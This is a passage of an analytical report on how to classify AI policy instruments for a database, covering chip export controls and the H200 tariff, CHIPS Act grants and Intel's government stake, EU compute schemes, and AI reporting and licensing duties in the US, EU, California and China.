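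The goal of "leadership" doesn't determine how to classify an export control either, because people use it to argue for opposite policies. Matt Pottinger, a former Trump adviser on Asia, told Congress that selling chips to China would hurt the United States in the AI race, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Both men appeal to American strength in AI, so a coder who records "technology leadership" as the aim should also record whether the instrument tightens or loosens trade.

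Export controls are best classified one instrument at a time, because a single label for "US chip controls" would hide the difference between the November and January rules. Judged by its text, the November rule is a security measure, while the January rule can reasonably be classified as both.

### How trade law treats export restrictions

Trade law classifies export measures by the tool used, and the aim matters only if a government needs a defence. Under Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main WTO treaty on goods, members may not restrict exports through quotas, licences or other measures, with some exceptions, such as temporary bans during food shortages. The article doesn't apply to "duties, taxes or other charges". A member can therefore usually tax chip exports, unless it has promised not to, but it needs an exception to license them at its discretion.

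The prohibition covers more than formal bans. Bown and Wang describe how Japan agreed in 1986, under threat of US tariffs, to limit its chip exports to the United States and other countries. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan in *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors*. The panel found that licensing delays of up to three months were export restrictions. It also counted Japan's system of official monitoring and guidance as a restriction, though it was not legally binding, because in practice it led companies to stop selling abroad below cost. Borrás and Edquist's scheme would class such guidance as a soft instrument, so a soft instrument can still be a restriction in trade law. The agreement also shows that a limit on chip exports can have a purely commercial purpose, since American chipmakers wanted higher prices.

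A government that restricts exports for security reasons can rely on Article XXI of the GATT. It lets members take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as when the action relates to trade in arms and military supplies or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each member is the sole judge of whether the exception applies. WTO panels have rejected this view since 2019, when the panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* decided that it could review whether an emergency existed. In December 2022 panels rejected the US security defence for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body had no members left to hear the case, so the rulings never took effect.

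China's complaint about the chip controls has produced no panel report. If a panel did rule, the clause on military supplies might cover chips for an army's data centre, but applying it to every large Chinese cloud customer would be a stretch. The United States would probably have to show an emergency. A US win would show only that the exception's conditions were met, not that officials had no commercial motive. A coder can therefore use the legal defence as evidence of the stated aim, but not as confirmation that it was the real aim.

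### What the measured effects can tell a coder

Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre produced the most detailed trade study of these controls. They used monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on exports of 32 products in the chip supply chain from the United States and six other exporters, including the EU, Japan and Taiwan. They took the dates of four rounds of US controls, from June 2020 to November 2023, from Global Trade Alert. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change in exports of controlled products to China with the change for products and destinations that the controls didn't cover.

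US chip exports to China fell by 21%, but US exports of chipmaking equipment showed no statistically significant change. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66.2% on average, or roughly $11.45 billion a year, compared with the period before the controls. The EU's rose by 139% and Japan's by 65%. Taiwan was the only one of these exporters whose sales of chips and equipment shrank. The increase in equipment sales became visible after about eight months and persisted.

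The 21% figure is weak evidence about AI chips in particular. The trade codes are too broad to separate AI processors from many ordinary ones, and TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, so shipments to China may not appear in US export data. The equipment result could also have other causes. The design removes shocks that affect all of a country's trade with China in a given month, but China was subsidising its own chip plants and may have bought machines early in case more countries restricted them. Either would raise demand for equipment specifically and look like an effect of the US controls.

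Evidence on innovation is more limited. Bonnet and colleagues summarise Anwar and co-authors, who found that targeted Chinese companies that relied on US imports became more innovative, while US suppliers of the targeted products became less so. They also cite Crosignani and co-authors, who found that US suppliers cut ties with restricted Chinese customers and then lost profits, market value and staff, while the Chinese companies rebuilt their supply chains. Both results concern companies affected by particular controls and may not hold for a rule that covers a whole country.

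These findings help in judging the controls but not in classifying them. If effects determined type, the same US rules would count as export promotion for European toolmakers and innovation policy for China, though US policymakers intended neither. Bonnet and colleagues also express the fall in US chip exports as equivalent to an export tax of 4–7%. This helps show the size of the effect, but the control is still a licence rather than a tax.

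A control's effects can be a reason to reconsider its inferred aim, especially if officials responded to them. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands restricted some exports of chipmaking equipment in agreement with the United States. The United States may have wanted allies to match its controls for security reasons, to close gaps, or for commercial reasons, to stop foreign toolmakers from taking American companies' customers. The response is consistent with both aims, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

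### The payment for chip sales to China

Journalists, lawyers and politicians have called the payment attached to H200 sales a fee, an export tax and a tariff. Legally, it is an import tariff, but it became one in an unusual way.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, including the H20. Nvidia said in its quarterly report that month that the government had not published any regulation codifying the arrangement. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, for 25%. According to Cameron, Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for half the proceeds, Huang had offered 15%, and they settled on 25%.

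Two documents put the H200 deal into law. The first is Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), which the president signed on 14 January 2026. It puts a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The second is the new licence policy, which took effect the next day. It requires an American laboratory to test the chips in the United States before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country first, and the importer pays the tariff.

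Other details make the tariff work like a charge on exports. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, through a refund known as drawback, but EY (2026) notes that this refund is not available here. Unlike a revenue share, the tariff is based on a chip's declared import value rather than its sale price. If a company declared a chip at $20,000 on import and sold it in China for $30,000, the tariff would be $5,000, about 17% of the sale price.

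The choice of label has legal consequences, because each description of the payment falls under different rules.

| If the payment is | US law | GATT |
|---|---|---|
| An import tariff | Section 232 allows it if it adjusts imports that threaten security | Conflicts with the US commitment to zero duty on chips, unless an exception applies |
| An export tax | The Constitution forbids it | Generally allowed |
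| A licence fee | The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications | Limited to the approximate cost of the service |

Of the three forms, American law clearly permits only the tariff in principle, and that is the form the US government chose. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether this particular tariff qualifies. If its purpose is to charge for permission to export, it may not adjust imports, and critics could describe the scheme as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Defenders could reply that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. No court has settled the question, and it isn't clear who could bring a case. The chip companies have little reason to sue, since they might lose their licences if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders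 went to court in January 2026, but they asked for company records rather than an end to the arrangement.

A coder should make two linked records, one for the import tariff and one for the amended licence policy. They use different tools under different laws, and the licence rule doesn't mention the payment. The tariff's stated aims are national security and, less prominently, domestic chipmaking. The proclamation cites insufficient American production and allows further exemptions for uses that strengthen it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) announces the tariff under a heading about supporting the American semiconductor industry. On the face-value rule, this makes the tariff industrial policy. Huang's account of the bargaining suggests that officials also wanted revenue, so revenue belongs in the inferred field.

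The tariff should be classified as "in force, little used". The proclamation appears to remain in force, and the November rule's summary doesn't withdraw the January licence policy. Few chips have passed through the arrangement. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. Some deliveries followed in August, when China approved them under its own case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Huang returned as chief executive six days later, and it is unclear whether the decision still stands, but it doesn't repeal the tariff in either case.

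### China's draft controls on AI technologies

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

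This announcement contains two instruments, a licensing system and a registration duty. The licensing system is a draft, so its status is "announced" and its start date is empty. The registration duty already applies. The two need separate entries because entering only the draft would omit the duty that binds companies now, while marking the whole package as in force would record a licence requirement that does not yet apply.

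How to classify the registration duty depends on what officials can do with a filing. If they can refuse it, or hold it until the company changes its plans, the duty is a licensing requirement, even if it is called registration. If the company can go ahead once it has filed, the duty is a reporting requirement. Practice may also differ from the text of the rule, as it did with Japan's slow licences in the 1980s.

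The draft also fits the trade schemes awkwardly, because the UN classification deals with goods and most of the 23 items are technologies. Chapter P is still the nearest category. Only the items on computing clusters clearly belong in a collection limited to compute, so the coder should split the list by target.

China's commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one purpose of the controls and said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Taken at face value, this statement puts the controls under "other intention". A wish to keep valuable technology at home would count as industrial policy. That motive is plausible given China's other support for the sector, but it should not be recorded without a statement or a design feature that points to it. The exemption for access through websites and apps is weak evidence of this motive. It lets Chinese companies keep selling AI services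 abroad while the models stay in China, but it could also reflect a judgement that hosted models are easier to supervise.

The exemption also makes comparison with the United States difficult. The November rule extended US controls to remote use of chips, while the Chinese draft exempts remote use of models. It also dropped the US control category for model weights, a month after China proposed to restrict models. A database that filed all of this under "AI export controls" would show both governments tightening at the same time, and only the target field would show that the United States was restricting computing power while China was proposing to restrict models.

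## Classifying chip and compute subsidies

Public money for AI hardware can pay for making chips or for using compute, and the label "AI subsidy" covers both. A grant for a chip factory may take years to add computing power, and the factory can sell its output anywhere. A voucher for cloud services gives a start-up more computing time within weeks but does not build new capacity. The target field should therefore record which of the two the money supports.

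### Support for making chips

The main US subsidy law in this field is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §4652* reproduces the section on factories, which requires the Commerce Department to encourage investment in US facilities and equipment for making, packaging or researching semiconductors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, the department can offer grants, loans and loan guarantees. A guarantee commits the government to repay the lender if the company can't, so it may never cost the government anything. By January 2025 the department had awarded $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans. Adding the two overstates the subsidy, because companies must repay the loans.

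Even for grants, a record needs separate fields for money set aside, awarded and paid, because the amounts can differ widely. The law set aside $39 billion for manufacturing grants. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in August 2026 that awards stood at $31.5 billion, for 49 projects at 24 companies, and that the department had paid out $13.1 billion of this. The programme is still open. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that the current notice for manufacturing projects sets no minimum or maximum award but rules out projects that are too small.

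A factory grant fits the OECD list badly. The nearest type is a grant for business research and innovation, but most of this money buys buildings and machines, often to run a process that the company has already developed. The CHIPS Act also funds research through a separate office, and both offices are part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency (NIST, 2024). GlobalFoundries has dealt with both. The award that the department amended in October 2026 supports two factories, so it is not a research grant. In July, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* also described a plan to give the company up to $300 million to speed up research on optical links placed beside AI processors. That would be a research grant, although a letter of intent only counts as "announced". A coder who filed everything under "CHIPS Act grants" would lose the distinction between factory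 and research funding.

The law's investment tax credit, Section 48D of the tax code, differs from the grants because officials don't choose the recipients. Any company that meets the conditions can claim 35% of its qualified investment in a factory for chips or chipmaking equipment, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*. A July 2025 law raised the rate from 25% to 35% for property that enters service after 2025, according to Counsel Stack's notes on the statute. That law amended the existing credit, so the change doesn't need a new record.

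A company can also request the credit as a direct payment, according to the accounting firm BDO's *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies*. A chipmaker that owes little tax can therefore still receive the money. This makes the credit feel like a grant to the company, but the policy instrument is still tax relief.

The OECD's category for firms describes research tax relief, which doesn't fit the credit. The Treasury's final rule (reproduced in Justia, 2024) bases the credit on the cost of property that enters service as part of a factory. A lithography machine qualifies, but a chip designer's salary normally doesn't. Classifying the credit as research tax relief would make a country that built many factories appear to be spending heavily on research.

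To qualify for the credit, companies must begin construction by 31 December 2026. A factory begun that month can earn the credit when it enters service years later, so spending can continue after the scheme closes to new projects. 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*, reports that a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill on 19 November to extend the deadline by five years. The existing deadline stands unless Congress passes the bill.

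The credit belongs with support for making chips because its legal target is the factory. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls it a data-centre subsidy, based on who is likely to benefit, and argues that Congress should let it expire to stop subsidising the AI buildout. Data centres may well gain if the credit makes chips cheaper or more plentiful, but so may carmakers and phone companies.

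### Support for using compute

One way governments lower the cost of compute for users is to own the machines and give out time on them. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, has deployed 12 supercomputers, and researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It also oversees 19 "AI factories", centres that offer free support to small companies and start-ups.

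Governments can instead pay part of a private provider's price. Under the IndiaAI Mission, eligible users are limited to approved private companies, which supply the chips at agreed rates, and the Indian government covers up to 40% of the cost. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, which opened in 2025 with up to C$300 million, works more like a voucher because smaller companies choose their own cloud provider. The government then reimburses part of the bill, with a larger share for Canadian compute.

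The EU's planned AI gigafactories use another arrangement, in which the public sector is a customer. Private-led consortia will build and run up to seven very large data centres, and EuroHPC and several member states will buy computing time from them. EuroHPC calls this public money an "anchor customer", a buyer whose early commitment makes it easier to raise private capital. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four planned sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000.

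Most of the €30 billion headline figure is not a subsidy, because about €20 billion of it is private investment that officials hope to attract. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, puts EU and national funding at up to €10 billion. Open Future reports that the only firm EU commitment in July was around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Most of the rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which has not started. Coding the full €30 billion as public spending would therefore overstate planned public funding by a factor of three, and the roughly €2 billion that is committed or expected as matching funds by a factor of about fifteen.

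The right status for government purchases of gigafactory time is "announced", because no government has bought any yet. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that 18 member states signed the joint purchasing agreement. Bidding for one part of the tender closed on 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC extended the deadline for the other to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

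The gigafactory plan contains two instruments. Buying compute time from the operators is procurement, and passing that time on to users is public provision. They have different targets, and either could exist alone, since a government could buy compute for its own ministries or give away time on machines it already owned. The record for public provision must stay incomplete for now because EuroHPC promises "more affordable" services but has not announced what users will pay.

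| Support | Tool | OECD list | UN chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| US factory grant | Grant | Grant for business research (loose fit) | L, subsidies |
| US factory loan | Loan | Loan for innovation in firms (loose fit) | L |
| US investment credit | Tax relief | No suitable category (the type for firms covers only research tax relief) | L |
| Government stake in a chipmaker | Equity | Equity financing | L |
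| Time on a EuroHPC supercomputer | Public provision | Research and technical infrastructures | No clear place |
| EU purchase of gigafactory time | Procurement | Procurement programme, if the purchase counts as innovation | No clear place, unless the tender shuts out foreign suppliers (M) |
| Canadian and Indian help with compute bills | Grant or discount | Innovation voucher | No clear place |

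The last column has gaps because the UN classification covers only goods, and computing time is a service. Someone who needs a complete table could extend chapter L to services, as long as they mark those entries as their own addition.

The OECD list has the opposite problem. It has a category for public compute, "Research and technical infrastructures", but the category suits only some users. It is accurate when a physicist runs a simulation on a public supercomputer. The gigafactories will also serve companies, and the plans include inference. A start-up that answers customers' queries on subsidised machines isn't doing research, but the OECD label would be the same. The coder should keep the label and record the intended users and uses in separate fields, so that anyone studying support for science can leave out the commercial part.

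### What trade law counts as a subsidy

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures defines subsidies more strictly than any of these schemes. A measure is a subsidy under the agreement if it passes two tests, but most of the agreement's rules apply only if the measure also passes a third.

A subsidy requires a financial contribution by a government or public body. This includes grants, loans, share purchases, loan guarantees, taxes the government chooses not to collect, and goods or services it provides other than general infrastructure. The contribution must also confer a benefit, meaning the recipient gets better terms than it could get on the market. Finally, the subsidy must be specific, meaning the law or its administration limits it to certain companies, industries or regions.

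The tests don't depend on a measure's aim, so a factory grant that a government makes purely for security is still a subsidy. A subsidy isn't necessarily illegal, though. The agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic rather than imported goods. Other subsidies can be challenged only if they harm another member's interests.

Intel's 2024 grant, worth up to $7.865 billion for factories in the United States, easily qualifies as a specific subsidy. The government's agreement to transfer money is a financial contribution, and it confers a benefit because no private investor would provide that much on the same terms. The government receives a share of each project's cash flow above certain thresholds, which reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it. The grant is specific because the statute funds only semiconductors and the materials and machines used to make them.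 The tax credit qualifies for much the same reasons. Any eligible chipmaker can claim it, but it is still specific because the law limits it to one industry.

The gigafactories are much harder to classify, and the answer differs for operators and users. For an operator, the public contribution is a purchase of computing time. The agreement's definition of a subsidy covers government purchases of goods but doesn't mention purchases of services. In the dispute over US support for Boeing, a WTO panel concluded that purchases of services were deliberately excluded, but in 2012 the Appellate Body declared that conclusion to have no legal effect and left the question open. Even if the purchase counts, it confers a benefit only if the EU pays more than a commercial customer would or accepts terms that no commercial customer would. Early payments towards construction would look more like a grant.

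The government provides users with a service, which is clearly a financial contribution, and free or cheap computing time is clearly a benefit. Specificity is harder to show, because researchers, public bodies and companies in any industry are supposed to have access. A preference for small firms doesn't necessarily make the subsidy specific, because the agreement treats company size as a neutral criterion if eligibility is automatic. A complainant would have a better case if a committee picks the most promising applicants, or if a few AI developers get most of the computing time. The complainant would still have to connect the cheap compute to some product, because the agreement concerns trade in goods.

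A trade ministry that counted only specific subsidies would include nearly all US factory support and perhaps very little of Europe's access scheme. That count would suit the ministry's purposes, but it would be a poor measure of how much each government spends on AI.

### Conditions attached to the money

Governments usually attach conditions to chip subsidies. CHIPS Act recipients, for example, may not expand chipmaking in certain foreign countries beyond set limits, and they face restrictions on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. These conditions resemble export controls or limits on foreign investment, so a coder may be tempted to give them separate records.

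A useful test is whether a duty would bind a company that never took the subsidy. The expansion limit binds only recipients of CHIPS money, which may have to repay their awards if they break it. The CHIPS law doesn't stop other chipmakers from building abroad. The limit is therefore part of the subsidy, with its own tool code. An export control on machines for the same foreign factory is a separate instrument because it binds every exporter. A grant clause that merely requires the recipient to obey that export control adds no new duty and needs no code.

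Subsidy awards increasingly include equity as a condition. Under all seven of the July letters of intent, which total $874 million, the department will take a minority, non-controlling stake in the company "as a condition for receiving the funds". NIST (2026) used the same wording in May for quantum-computing companies. The stake wouldn't exist without the award, so each of these deals is one instrument with two tool codes, grant and equity. But the government may hold the shares long after its last payment, so the record needs separate dates for the funding and the shareholding.

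Conditions also change more often than the awards themselves. GAO found that the department had amended the awards of 14 companies, and Manufacturing Dive reports that the changes covered milestones, workforce activities and equity or profit-sharing. These amendments to existing records can make a subsidy much more or less generous without changing its announced amount, which is the only figure many databases keep.

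### How Intel's grant became a government stake

The largest of these changes came in August 2025. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 22 August, describes an agreement under which the government would pay Intel about $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, roughly a tenth of the company. About $5.7 billion of the money was the unpaid part of the 2024 factory grant, and about $3.2 billion was funding for Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies.

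The portion of the factory grant that Intel had already received, about $2.2 billion, remains a grant. The $5.7 billion is the same award in a new form, so the coder should keep its identifier, record the date of the change and switch the tool to equity. Secure Enclave continues on its own terms, with shares released from escrow as the government pays, so it needs a separate record. Entering the full $8.87 billion as a new investment while leaving the old grants open would count the money twice.

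The government also received warrants, or rights to buy more shares at a fixed price. It can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, the part that makes chips for other companies. In practice the warrants penalise a sale of the factories, so they should be classified as conditions. The shares give officials little formal control, because the department must usually vote as Intel's board recommends.

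Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists other conditions that were removed, including the project milestones, the workforce requirements and the government's share of cash flow. The limits on foreign expansion and joint research stayed, as did a ban on spending the awards on facilities abroad or on share buybacks. A week later, the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter complaining that the deal had "no meaningful strings attached". That is a fair criticism of the lost milestones, but a database entry that recorded the deal as unconditional would be wrong.

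| Field | Grant, November 2024 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Grant | Equity |
| Target | Specific factory projects | Intel as a company, with limits on spending abroad |
| OECD list | Grant for business research (loose fit) | Equity financing |
| UN chapter | L | L |
| Hood; Borrás and Edquist | Treasure; economic | Treasure; economic |
| Benefit in trade law | Clear | Doubtful |
| Conditions | Milestones, workforce duties, cash-flow share, foreign limits | Foreign limits, limits on use of the money, warrants |

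The broad labels stay the same, but the trade-law benefit changes, which matters most for anyone adding up subsidies. The $8.87 billion works out to about $20.47 a share, which Intel told investors was below the market price. Buying shares at a discount does not clearly benefit the company. According to *Rejection will have consequences* (Stan, 2026), President Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion.

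Whether the money is treated as payment for the shares or as a grant, Intel gave the government shares worth more than the money it received. Intel also warned that it would no longer get the lower operating costs the grants would have brought. One could reply that the market price already included hopes of government support, or that no private investor would have put so much money into the company at that moment. Still, a database that changed "$8.9 billion grant" to "$8.9 billion equity" without changing its subsidy total would probably overstate the help Intel received.

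The amount field should record what the government paid, because the value of the stake changes too much to be useful. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, puts it at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Comparisons between countries also need care. 박 reports that Intel's former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, compared the $47.5 billion capital of China's latest national chip fund with the $39 billion in US manufacturing grants. The Chinese fund buys stakes in companies and can hope to sell them later, so the two figures aren't directly comparable as measures of support.

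Courts could still undo the Intel deal. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026 to challenge the stake as illegal, and the Commerce Department had the case moved to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Stan reports that, in court documents, a department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms. A hearing is due on 10 December. A piece published by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the legal basis for taking equity in exchange for these grants is weak. It counts about 30 government deals with companies, so a ruling could affect more than one record.

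Evidence that the government pressured Intel doesn't change the type of policy tool, since the government holds the shares whether or not Intel wanted to issue them. But it does make "investment" a misleading description of how the government got the shares, so the coder should note the dispute beside the label. If a court cancels the agreement, the coder should date the reversal and keep the equity period in the record's history, because researchers will need to know what Intel's terms were before the reversal.

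## Classifying licensing and reporting requirements

Licensing and reporting requirements both make companies send documents to officials, and people often use "licensing", "registration" and "notification" for the same rule. A rule is a licensing requirement if the company has to keep waiting when officials don't answer, and a reporting requirement if it can go ahead anyway.

### Six kinds of duty

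| Duty | What the company must do | What the authority may do in reply | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before acting | Apply, then wait | Approve, refuse or set conditions | Licence |
| Registration | Enter itself, a product or its chips on an official list | Return an incomplete entry | Reporting duty |
| Notification above a threshold | Tell the authority that it has crossed a set line | Check the claim and apply further duties | Reporting duty |
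| Disclosure on request | Answer when officials ask | Ask for more, or penalise silence | Reporting duty |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Find out who is renting its computers | Inspect the provider's records | Customer check |
| Voluntary access for government testers | Nothing, unless it agrees to take part | Test the model and give advice | Voluntary agreement |

Permission can be granted to a company or for a specific activity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would require developers to get an authority's approval before a training run, while two would license the developers or users themselves. A licensed developer might not have to seek approval before each run, so the target field should record whether the permission covers the company or the run.

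Some rules require a company to file its plans and wait for a set period, such as 30 days, after which it may proceed unless officials have refused. Because officials can refuse, this is a licence with a deadline. A registration duty, such as China's for AI exports, is also licensing if officials may refuse a complete entry. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. On its own, such a registry is reporting, because inspectors learn where the chips are but the owner remains free to use them.

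Requirements to disclose information on request are easy to overlook because companies may not disclose anything until officials ask. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and fine it for withholding them. This duty applies to developers that have never received a demand, so the instrument is in force even if officials have never used it.

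Voluntary access is the only one of the six that a company can decline without breaking a rule. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Ansari notes that this arrangement avoids outdated thresholds but depends on developers continuing to cooperate.

### The 2023 reporting duty and its legal basis

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training, or intending to train, very large models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. According to a memo on the US government's existing powers over AI by LawAI, a legal research institute, companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" their training and its security, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which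 people try to make a model misbehave).

The order gave officials no power to stop a training run after reading a report, so it counts as a reporting requirement. It added to what Sastry and colleagues call visibility.

The order's legal basis suggests a different policy type. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president influence industry for national defence. The relevant provision appears to be section 705, which lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". According to LawAI, the Commerce Department has mostly used this provision for industrial-base assessments, which are surveys of industries that matter to defence. The department last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. A coder who sorted measures by statute would group the 2023 duty with those surveys and probably classify it as industrial policy.

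The content of the duty doesn't fit that label. It covered red-teaming results, which are of little use in a survey of industrial capacity, and it appeared in a section headed "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI". LawAI also points out that these reports had no end date, whereas past surveys described an industry at one moment. Critics of the order objected that the statute "is about production… not restriction", an argument LawAI considers legally dubious. Whether or not the objection is legally sound, it shows how far the order's aim was from the statute's usual one.

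The EU's AI Act has a similar mismatch. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise rules for the internal market, which is an economic power, but many of its duties concern health, safety and fundamental rights. Legislators and presidents use the powers they have, so the legal basis is weak evidence of an instrument's aim. It is better evidence of the tool. For example, a duty resting only on Section 705, which covers information gathering, could hardly be a licence. The legal basis should therefore have its own field, which coders can use to check the tool but shouldn't use to infer the aim.

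The start date of the 2023 duty is also hard to establish. LawAI found that the department announced on social media that it had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but had published no rule or notice about them when LawAI wrote its memo. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The record should cite the announcement as the source for the start date and list the duty's status as "revoked". Ansari argues that the episode proved that governments can administer compute-based reporting. Because so little has been published about the reports, the episode is weak evidence that companies filed complete ones.

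### Current duties in the EU and California

The EU and California both use a compute threshold to identify models that need extra scrutiny, but neither requires developers to get permission to train one.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Duty tied to it | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
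| What the authority may do | Reject the developer's case for an exemption; fine it; have it restrict or withdraw a model | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since August 2025, with fines available since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

Under the EU rule, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole market or society. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, but it never needs approval to start or continue training. The notification is a reporting duty that triggers other duties, and the coder should link the records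 for all of them.

California's law requires developers to publish reports on new models and to report incidents to the state's emergency services office. Only the incident reports are a reporting requirement in the strict sense, and a recipient field is a simple way to record the difference. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. This duty governs conduct as well as disclosure, so it belongs in a separate record.

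Congress could still displace California's rules. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan discussion draft would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. A discussion draft doesn't change anyone's duties, so the state law's status remains "in force".

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Several governments have considered requiring companies that rent out computers to identify their customers, which the companies can do more easily than a government can. The idea is modeled on "know your customer" rules, which make banks verify who owns an account. According to Ansari, a compute provider would check a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose.

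Koopmanschap and Barten classify these customer checks as "authorization", alongside approval for training runs. That makes sense if the provider must turn away customers who fail. But the provider decides, under rules set by the state, and the customer never applies to an official. If the provider only has to keep records, no one authorises anything. The tool is therefore a customer check, with an extra code for reporting if the provider must pass on the results and another for prohibition if it must refuse some customers.

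A coder could also easily record the 2023 order as creating a duty that did not yet exist. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, and the department published a proposal in January 2024. Ansari describes the order as imposing these checks, but unless the coder can find a final rule, the right status is "announced".

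Customers can evade such checks by going to another provider if one refuses them, or by splitting a large job among several so that no provider sees all of it. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The proposal would need two classification codes because it combines a customer check with a notification above a threshold.

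### The American arrangements of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and cybersecurity. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, three agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, reports that the framework was to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

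CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, and Conner found it still unpublished in mid-October. The threshold is a classified test result, so an outsider can't work out which models the framework covers. The coder should enter "classified" for the threshold, which is more informative than a blank.

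Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, probably because US export rules can treat showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, as LawAI explains, and a public service can't easily check each user's nationality. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

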